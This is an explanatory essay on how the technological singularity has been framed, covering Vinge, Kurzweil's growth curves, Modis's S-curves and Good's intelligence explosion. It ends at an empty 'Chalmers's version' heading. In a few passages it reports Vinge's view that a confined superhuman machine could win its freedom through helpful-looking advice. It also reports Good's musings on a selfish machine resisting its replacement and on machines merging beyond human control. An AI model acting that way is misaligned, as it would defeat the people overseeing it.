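# How the technological singularity has been framed: life extension, enhancement and the growth of intelligence

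## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. The intelligence might belong to a machine, to a network of machines and their users, or to humans whose minds technology has improved. The idea took its present form in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in the writing of the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge. It has since attracted computer scientists, philosophers, economists and many people who want the singularity to happen soon, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines it broadly as an event or phase that will radically change civilization, which could include a change that takes hours or one that takes a century.

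Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, whether it runs on a computer or in an enhanced brain. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human limits on lifespan, intellect and body. Several leading writers on the singularity have been transhumanists, but a person can expect the singularity without being a transhumanist, and vice versa.

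### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists applied the word to black holes. At the center of a black hole, the equations of general relativity predict an infinite density, which means they no longer give sensible answers. The Long Now Foundation, an organization that promotes long-term thinking, explains the metaphor with a line from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at such a point the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down." An event horizon surrounds the singularity. Light cannot escape from inside this boundary, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Writers on the technological singularity have used both the breakdown of known laws and the hidden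 region as metaphors, often without distinguishing them.

The earliest use of "singularity" for human history that Vinge knew of comes from a conversation with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and who died in 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled that they discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on. Ulam gives the conversation one sentence in a long memorial. He does not present it as von Neumann's exact words, gives no date, and leaves it unclear which of them came up with "singularity." Just before it, he quotes von Neumann worrying that people may lose their present curiosity about science.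 The recollection does not mention thinking machines. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes von Neumann as forecasting the arrival of the singularity, but one remembered conversation is weak evidence for that.

Vinge gave the word its modern sense. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* entry *Singularity*, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* for January 1983 as his first attempt in print. In that piece, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was writing partly as a novelist, and complained that nobody could set a realistic story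 more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

In the same interview, Vinge said that von Neumann's idea was not quite the same as his. Both expected a point beyond which nobody could know what came next, but von Neumann attributed this to very advanced technology in general, and Vinge to technology having made something smarter than its makers.

### Vinge's argument of 1993

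Ten years after the *Omni* piece, Vinge (1993) made a full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterward "the human era will be ended."

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single superhuman mind. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. Having several routes gave Vinge another reason for confidence, since the others could still succeed if one failed. His idea of the singularity therefore includes enhanced human minds as well as AI, and he suspected that enhancing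 human minds would be easier than building new ones.

Three of the four routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on extending the remarkably steady curve along which computers had improved for decades. AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years predicting success within thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

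That window was uncertain, as Vinge's account of a workshop in August 1992 shows. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come, and progress in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive some time after the hardware. At the end of 2026, four years of his window remain.

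Vinge argued that this invention would end an era because it would think so much faster than people. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection would. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from animals. It could also design better minds, as the mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965, and each new generation would then take less time to arrive than the one before.

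Vinge argues that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." This shows only that everyone has a reason to break a ban, which is true of many bans that more or less hold. Whether this one would hold depends on how well rivals can monitor each other and how much they fear the result. Vinge does not discuss monitoring, and he asserts without argument that governments would press on even in "deadly fear" of the outcome.

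Vinge thought the same pressure would defeat attempts to control superhuman machines. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would, over some years of its own time, come up with helpful-looking advice that happened to set it free. A machine built with strict rules would be less able than machines without them, so competitors would prefer those. He wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad" and might include human extinction. But he thought people still had some freedom to choose the starting conditions, and that small actions could have large effects, though he admitted that it might not be clear which actions were right.

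### Framing

Someone who accepts every factual claim in that essay could call for a ban, faster research or computer brain implants for everyone. Which of these seems natural depends a good deal on framing, which means presenting a subject so that certain problems, causes, values and remedies stand out and others recede. In an influential 1993 article, the communication scholar Robert Entman distinguished four functions of a frame: defining a problem, identifying a cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy. A text may perform only some of them.

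In his essay, Vinge defines the problem as people soon losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth, and he attributes this to hardware and human competitiveness. His moral judgment wavers between awe and dread. He wrote that, for all his optimism, he would sometimes feel more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He offers little remedy beyond good starting conditions and more research on joining people to computers. Politics gets less attention, because there is little point in asking who should decide on an event, and by what right, once a writer has declared it unavoidable.

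Eden describes two singularities, framed in opposite ways, and blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing them up. In one, AI overtakes its makers and, without precautions, becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and leave disease, aging and hunger behind. The two differ on each of Entman's functions. In the first, the problem is a loss of control caused by careless engineering, the event is a catastrophe, and the remedy is caution. In the second, the problem is human frailty caused by biology, the event is a rescue, and the remedy is speed.

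### Three schools of thought

By 2007 the word was used so widely that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a party to the dispute, tried to sort out its uses in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest "core claim" and an ambitious "strong claim."

The core claim of *accelerating change* is that people misjudge the future because they expect about as much change ahead as they have already lived through. Technology speeds up its own development, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. His 2005 definition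 of the singularity, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a "future period" of very rapid and deep change rather than a point, and does not mention superior minds.

Vinge's school is the *event horizon*. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and all social and technical progress has come from human brains. The school's core claim is that when technology improves on those brains, or on what they can do, the future will differ from the past in kind and not just in its gadgets. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. A person must play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to know where it will move next. By the same reasoning, a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do.

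The third school, the *intelligence explosion*, starts from the observation that technology comes from intelligence. If technology can also raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. People with computer interfaces in their brains, for example, would probably use their added intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version, the process keeps accelerating because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement yields about ten in all before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, each round is bigger than the last, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in this school.

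The core claims support one another. If technology is speeding up, someone is more likely to improve on human intelligence soon; better minds would then speed technology up further; and a world in which new kinds of minds do the inventing should be stranger than one in which humans do. The strong claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who takes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extends it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, nobody can make that forecast, because it requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do. If the strong explosion claim is right, the forecast rate is far too slow, because engineers who think at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than human engineers. These two strong claims also conflict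 with each other, because expecting new minds to keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits is a prediction about what they will do.

Evidence for one school is therefore not always evidence for another. Decades of steady gains in computing are good evidence for the modest form of accelerating change, but they don't show whether each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to 0.9 or 1.1 further improvements.

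### Nine meanings, or a formula

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature, though he agreed that Yudkowsky's three were the main groupings. Some of the others are closely related to those three, such as technology that helps to make better technology, or the arrival of a superintelligence with no claim about what follows. Others differ more. In a *phase transition*, life shifts to a new form of organization, for instance when posthumans succeed humans or humanity becomes something like a single organism. In a *complexity disaster*, a more interconnected world brings greater benefits but also grows less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. The singularity can also mean the *inflexion point* of an S-shaped curve, when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.

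The meaning closest to the mathematics has hardly any defenders. It holds that progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time. Exponential growth never does that: a quantity that doubles every two years gets enormous, but it is finite on any date one cares to name. Suppose instead that knowledge X grows at the rate

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite on a definite date. With φ = 2 and a starting value X₀, for example, the solution is X(t) = X₀/(1 − gX₀t), and the denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(gX₀).

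Fairly modest assumptions can lead to this result. Sandberg discusses a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which output per person stays at subsistence, so better technology leads to more people. More people means more inventors, who build on earlier inventions. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to the square of its size, which is the case φ = 2. Economists often respond by choosing equations that never reach infinity. Sandberg thinks this throws away too much, since a model can describe the approach to some great change quite well and stop applying before anything becomes infinite. Vinge didn't claim that anything would become infinite either, and thought the suggestion of infinities was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He had liked the word because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need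 a more complicated one.

Sandberg also describes a case in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level, but progress seems flat and then seems to leap. This is because people barely notice differences among machines much less intelligent than they are, but the differences become obvious once the machines enter the narrow human range. Writers disagree about the scale and speed of the takeoff. It might be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or it might lift a whole economy, and it might happen on the timescale of computers or of history.

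Eden, unlike Sandberg, reduces the meanings to one formula: singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. Computing per dollar, economic output or intelligence speeds up, history reaches a turning point, and minds appear for which IQ scores are meaningless. Eden holds that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has these three features. The formula seems a fair summary of what people in the debate mostly expect, but it is too narrow as a definition, because Sandberg's straight-line case lacks only acceleration and von Neumann's remark lacks only superintelligence.

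The formula is more useful for showing where people disagree. In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both the acceleration and the superintelligence, and denies only that the arrival of superior minds would be a greater break than earlier steps in the growth of complexity.

### Can people say anything about minds greater than their own?

If the strong event-horizon claim is true, there is no sense in weighing the good and bad outcomes of a singularity, because nobody could tell one from another. To test Vinge's idea through argument, the economist Robin Hanson invited thirty-four people to comment on it, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed from September 6 to 20, 1998, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group.

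Hanson criticized Vinge's favorite analogy, in which posthumans are as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all. Hanson argued that any creature with language and general reasoning, as people have, should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, perhaps slowly and with help. Groups of people already understand and run things that no single member could.

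The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another. That is hard to reconcile with Vinge's own hope that people could improve the outcome by how they start it. The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. A forecast can be useful without being certain, as long as it makes some futures more likely than others. Physics already rules some out, since as far as anyone knows, no intelligence, however great, can send a signal faster than light.

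The Deep Blue example supports this side more than Vinge's. A weak player cannot predict the machine's moves but can predict with great confidence who will win. An observer who knows a capable agent's goal can predict the result without predicting how the agent will reach it. The rules of chess supply that goal, but somebody would have to know a superintelligence's aims, and Bostrom suggested that its makers would set them unless they made a serious mistake. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as the makers' control over those aims.

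Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and restated his claim more mildly: progress after the creation of superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favored the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find the level-headed view more plausible. He could picture a superhuman with a conscious part no deeper than a person's, but with vast unconscious machinery that would make it seem like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. He added that if the change came gradually, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death." In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable," though "he for some reason still likes to use that word."

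How much of the horizon is left depends on a distinction in Vinge's 1993 essay. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind running very fast. Given enough time, people could follow what it had done, much as they can read the papers of a very large laboratory. *Strong superhumanity* is a difference in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Only strongly superhuman minds could lie beyond the horizon. The question is therefore whether general reasoning is a threshold that humans have already crossed, with nothing comparable above it, as Hanson's argument implies, or whether there are further thresholds that humans cannot see from below. Nobody in the 1998 exchange had evidence that could settle this, and it is hard to say what would, other than meeting such a mind.

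Even so, the case for partial prediction does not depend on whether there are further thresholds. If there are, people may be unable to understand a superior mind's reasons but still able to predict some of its conduct. Hal Finney, a participant in the open discussion, observed that a butterfly knows nothing of why people do what they do, but its habit of fleeing large animals still serves it well. Physical limits would apply on both sides of any threshold. Particular inventions, and what it would be like to live among them, are much harder to forecast.

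Vinge also made specific predictions about the approach to a singularity, which are easier to check. He named lasting technological unemployment as one sign. Another was the way people build large computer systems. If they kept to "software engineering" and deterministic methods, he would bet that they would fail to manage the complexity and that no singularity would come. If the builders of very powerful systems turned to nondeterministic methods closer to biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful machines might be best described by comparing them to animals. The large neural networks behind current AI are much closer to the second approach, since developers train them instead of writing them out line by line.

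## The growth of computing as a forecast of the future

Vinge based his dates on the growth of computing power. He used a simple method that is older than computers, in which a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has been growing, decides what level of it would transform the world, and calculates when it will reach that level.

### From coal to transistors

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration." He chose coal as his measure of progress because world output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Adams later extended the law to thought itself, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. At the rate Adams observed, coal output would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew closer to tenfold. The sixty-year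 trend was a poor guide to later coal output, and an even weaker basis for predicting the growth of thought.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, proposed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The eighteen-month figure that people also quote comes from David House, another Intel executive. To predict from transistor counts when a machine will have a mind, forecasters also need an estimate of how much computing a mind requires.

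In a 1998 article, Moravec made an influential estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. He started from the retina because engineers understood it well enough to imitate it. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. This assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina and that programmers could imitate it as efficiently. Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, describes the similar comparison behind Kurzweil's date as "very crude." Such comparisons also don't specify what program the computer should run.

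### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) built a general theory on such trends. He argues that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps to make the next, which he calls accelerating returns. He describes two feedback loops. First, engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the next, as when they design a new chip on computers that run the old one. Second, as a technology gets cheaper and more useful, it attracts more money and people, so the growth rate itself rises.

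No single technology can grow like this forever. It improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off near its limits, in an S-curve. In Kurzweil's theory, a successor then takes over. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the last of the five technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 but thought computing would keep improving by other means.

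Suppose each technology improves computing a thousandfold over twenty years and then gives way to the next. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, so computing doubles about every two years. If one successor arrives ten years late, or improves computing only a hundredfold, overall growth slows. Kurzweil's chart contains four transitions from one technology to the next. These show that engineers have found successors before, but they are weak evidence for a law that engineers will always find one.

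Kurzweil also applies the law to technology in general and to the evolution of life. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A constant doubling time of ten years would give closer to 15,000, but he thinks the doubling time is getting shorter. The estimate is hard to interpret because there is no unit for measuring progress.

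Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest testing laws of this kind by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, or a second and worse Black Death could have brought down European states before the Renaissance. Anyone who believes that a law sets the pace of evolution and technology has to deny such possibilities. Moore's law does much better on this test, because it is hard to imagine the past fifty years of technological civilization without exponential gains in computing. Armstrong and colleagues therefore reject the general law but take the computing trend seriously, which seems right.

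### How much the date depends on the doubling time

Even if computing keeps growing exponentially, a small change in the doubling time greatly changes the forecast. Over thirty years, computing grows about a million-fold if it doubles every 1.5 years, but about 4,000-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years. A forecaster who thinks machines need a million times more computing would predict a wait of thirty years at the faster rate and fifty at the slower one.

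Even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the forecast date fairly little. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than Moravec thought, machines would need ten more doublings to match it, which would take 15 to 25 years at these two rates. Only an enormous error would delay the event beyond the lifetimes of people now alive. A minority at Vinge's workshop thought the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion, which would add 33 doublings, or 50 to 83 years.

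The price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. According to the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, but his own data put the real figure about a hundred times lower. That gap is between six and seven doublings, or a delay of about thirteen years if the price halves every two years. *Halfway to the Singularity* predicts that $1,000 will most likely buy between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second in 2045, which might still be less than Kurzweil expected for 2023.

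AI developers can make up some of the difference by buying more chips. The computing used to train a model depends on the budget as well as the price of chips, and a company can raise its budget tenfold much faster than chips become ten times cheaper. But a forecast that relies on growing budgets is partly a forecast of how much investors will spend, for which there is no equivalent of Moore's law.

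### S-curves and ceilings

The most persistent critic of Kurzweil's curves is the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth only looks exponential in its early stages. The standard S-curve, called the logistic, follows the rule

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

where M is the ceiling and α sets the speed. While X is tiny compared with M, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As X approaches M, growth stops. Modis calculates that the exponential is 15 percent above the logistic, a gap most people would notice, when X has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it.

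He also argues that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size, and that a technology already transforming society can therefore grow at most fourteenfold. Microprocessors are a counterexample. Computers were already changing offices and factories in 1990, when a leading Intel chip had about a million transistors, and by 2012 the largest chips had more than a billion.

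Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but argues that successive new technologies continue the growth. Modis replies that the successive S-curves lie along a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Kurzweil's response, as Fisher and Severini report it, is that they disagree only about how long this will take. That is a fair summary, and it shows why their dispute has lasted so long, since it is almost impossible to tell from the early part of an S-curve where the curve will level off.

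Modis has himself had trouble estimating where growth will stop. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and concluded that it had stopped growing at 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at around 92 percent and still rising.

### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil bases part of his case for acceleration on charts of turning points in history, which get closer together toward the present. Modis collected the data for one of the most prominent charts and has been frank about its weaknesses. He gathered 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so Modis added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the rest came from a biology professor's class assignment.

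Modis turns dates into amounts of change by defining a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and by assuming that all milestones are equally important. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years must therefore have brought ten times as much change as one followed by a gap of 500. The acceleration in the chart comes entirely from the dates getting closer together, so it depends on which events someone puts on the list.

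An exponential fitted to these data predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. An S-curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 and another in 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis found no sign of the milestones that the exponential had predicted through 2018.

His S-curve has not held up well either. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He expects the next around 2050. In 2012 he placed the peak of change in the mid-1990s. Using a new list of fourteen milestones, starting with fire, he now places it at AI. But by his formula, nobody can measure how much change AI brought until the next milestone arrives, so AI's position comes from the fitted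 curve.

Modis himself raised what may be the most serious objection to all such charts. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list will cluster near the present even if nothing is accelerating. An acquaintance once told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. This objection does not apply to Moore's law, which is based on transistor counts rather than on which events people remember.

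### From cheaper computing to output and ability

The Australian economist John Quiggin asked how the computing trend would affect the rest of the economy if it continued. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post signed John Q (2005), he argued that the answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, their spending rises by half and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, their spending falls by a quarter.

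In the first case, a growing share of the economy improves as fast as computing. Quiggin's example is communications. Productivity there had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, but around 1990 the growth rate jumped to about 70 percent for the kinds of communication that could be digitized. In the second case, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. He thought the elasticity in 2005 was slightly above one, so either case was possible.

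In a longer review, Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, pointed out that little had changed away from screens. A haircut took as long as it had a century earlier, and Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America by surface mail, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. Kurzweil's supporters could answer that sufficiently advanced technology will reach these activities too. That may be so, but this answer assumes that progress will spread from computing to everything else, which is what Quiggin was asking about. Kurzweil gives little help with this question. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* notes that in his 2005 book he avoided turning his ideas into forecasts of economic growth, though the 2001 essay has a quantitative theory.

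Quiggin also suggested that many problems may be like weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy takes several times more computing than the last. Exponential growth in computing would then produce only linear progress. That might be disappointing in forecasting, but steady improvement in a machine's reasoning could still take it past the best human.

Computing power can also grow without a matching growth in ability. One reader of the 2005 post, Matt McGrattan, objected that personal computers had become several orders of magnitude faster since the late 1980s, yet usable speech recognition was still nowhere near. He was right about 2005, but computers now transcribe ordinary speech well, after researchers found methods, mainly large neural networks, that could use much more computing and data to improve accuracy. The computing was necessary, but nobody could have predicted from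 chip speeds when researchers would find those methods. Moravec's hardware estimate has the same limitation. It can suggest when a certain kind of machine becomes affordable, but the ability may come later or, with a clever enough method, sooner.

The trend in computing also takes more and more work to maintain. Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. Keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of nearly 7 percent a year. Kurzweil's theory allows for this, since a successful technology attracts more resources. But the number of human researchers cannot grow at 7 percent a year indefinitely, so machines must eventually do some of the research for the cascade to continue.

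### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's past predictions offer a more direct test of his judgment. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged the statements, each in a random order. Each judged at least ten and one judged all 172, for a total of 531 judgments. To be fair to Kurzweil, they counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

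The volunteers marked 27 percent of the judgments true and 15 percent weakly true, about 42 percent in total. They marked 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false, and could not classify the rest. One volunteer made almost a third of the judgments, but averaging by volunteer hardly changed the results. A separate group, which worked without random ordering or blinding, was harsher, rating 57 percent false or weakly false.

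Whether 42 percent is a good score depends on how surprising the predictions were in 1999, which nobody can judge well in hindsight. Armstrong and colleagues thought many of them were quite specific and found the score impressive. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's assessments of himself, in which he gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. They advised trusting his model of exponential trends more than his personal judgment, because someone who scores himself so generously is not learning much from his mistakes. Kurzweil also had a business interest in the score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* lists the $15,000 executive courses at Singularity University, which he co-founded, among several ventures that depended on his credibility.

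Kurzweil's predictions did worse over twenty years. When 34 volunteers judged 105 statements he had made in 1999 about 2019, more than half of their verdicts were "false." They all rejected the prediction that convincing, all-enveloping virtual touch would be widely available. He had also expected most teaching to take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person, and exponential curves of computing don't measure that preference.

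### The old dates in 2026

Vinge's predicted window for superhuman intelligence ends in 2030. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's long-standing predictions that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029 and that the singularity, in which people merge with their machines, will follow by 2045. These dates once seemed eccentric, but in October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years (2028 or 2029). On November 25, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent and provisionally estimated it at 65 percent.

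The forecasts concern different levels of machine intelligence. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Kurzweil's standard for 2029. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is, judging by its name, a lower standard. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence, so AGI in 2029 would fall within his window only if superhuman intelligence followed within about a year. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between his two dates. Vinge and Kurzweil differ mostly on how quickly machines could improve machines.

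Kurzweil deserves credit for predicting AGI in 2029, a date that leaders in the field now find plausible. But AGI arriving that year would not show that the price of computing determines the date, since he was wrong about the price by a factor of a hundred. The forecasts also may not be independent of one another. Fisher and Severini make this point about the expert surveys in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used the surveys in place of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments, but many of the respondents may have taken their expectations from those same arguments, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

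### What belief in the curve does

Vinge argued that competition would make the singularity unavoidable. Fisher and Severini add that belief in the outcome intensifies the competition, because anyone who is certain that AGI will arrive has a strong reason to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called the coming future "unstoppable" in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Their argument is plausible, though they do not show that belief in inevitability made any particular company move faster, and ordinary profits would also give companies a reason to do so. They suggest that doubt about the forecast leaves governments and others more room to act.

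Kurzweil's interest in these curves began with a business problem. IEEE Spectrum reports that in his talks he says technology companies often fail because they bring out the right product at the wrong time. An inventor with this problem needs to know when the world will be ready, and leaves it to others to ask whether it should be. The forecast of the singularity keeps this outlook. In Entman's terms, the problem is that people are unprepared, the cause is a trend, and the remedy is to know the date and get ready. Like Vinge's essay, the forecast leaves out the question of whether to build such machines at all.

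Modis draws a different curve but gives human choice even less of a role. He suggests that environmentalists who opposed nuclear power behaved like "puppets" of deeper forces, and that if Ralph Nader had not campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, someone else would have. Yet Moore's law, the most regular curve in the debate, may depend heavily on people's decisions. Kurzweil mentions but does not pursue the view of Randy Isaac, a research manager at IBM, that the law is "a set of industry expectations and goals." If Isaac was even partly right, transistor counts kept doubling on schedule because chipmakers had agreed on the schedule and spent what was needed to meet it.

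## The intelligence explosion, or machines that design better machines

Vinge and Kurzweil based their dates for the singularity on the growth of hardware, but both expected machines to take over improving machines. I. J. Good's classic argument for this feedback loop, known as the intelligence explosion, does not depend on any trend in hardware. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs.

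### Good's argument and his condition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make.

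Writers who quote the passage often omit the end of Good's sentence, which the technology site Gizmodo includes. It adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

By Good's definition, such a machine could design better ones, but an explosion also requires each new machine to be skilled enough at design to keep the gains coming quickly. Good gives no reason in this passage to expect that. He also compares the machine with one clever person. Thousands of engineers work on a modern chip, and a machine could far surpass any one of them without surpassing all of them together.

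In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had already described an "explosion" after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race," depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value.

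Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how the explosion might begin. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

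Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought, the machines could meet at a summit and would presumably decide to merge. These two proposals are hard to reconcile, because machines that can decide to merge are already making the kind of decision the United Nations was supposed to control.

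Despite these dangers, Good wanted the machine built soon. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

### Chalmers's version

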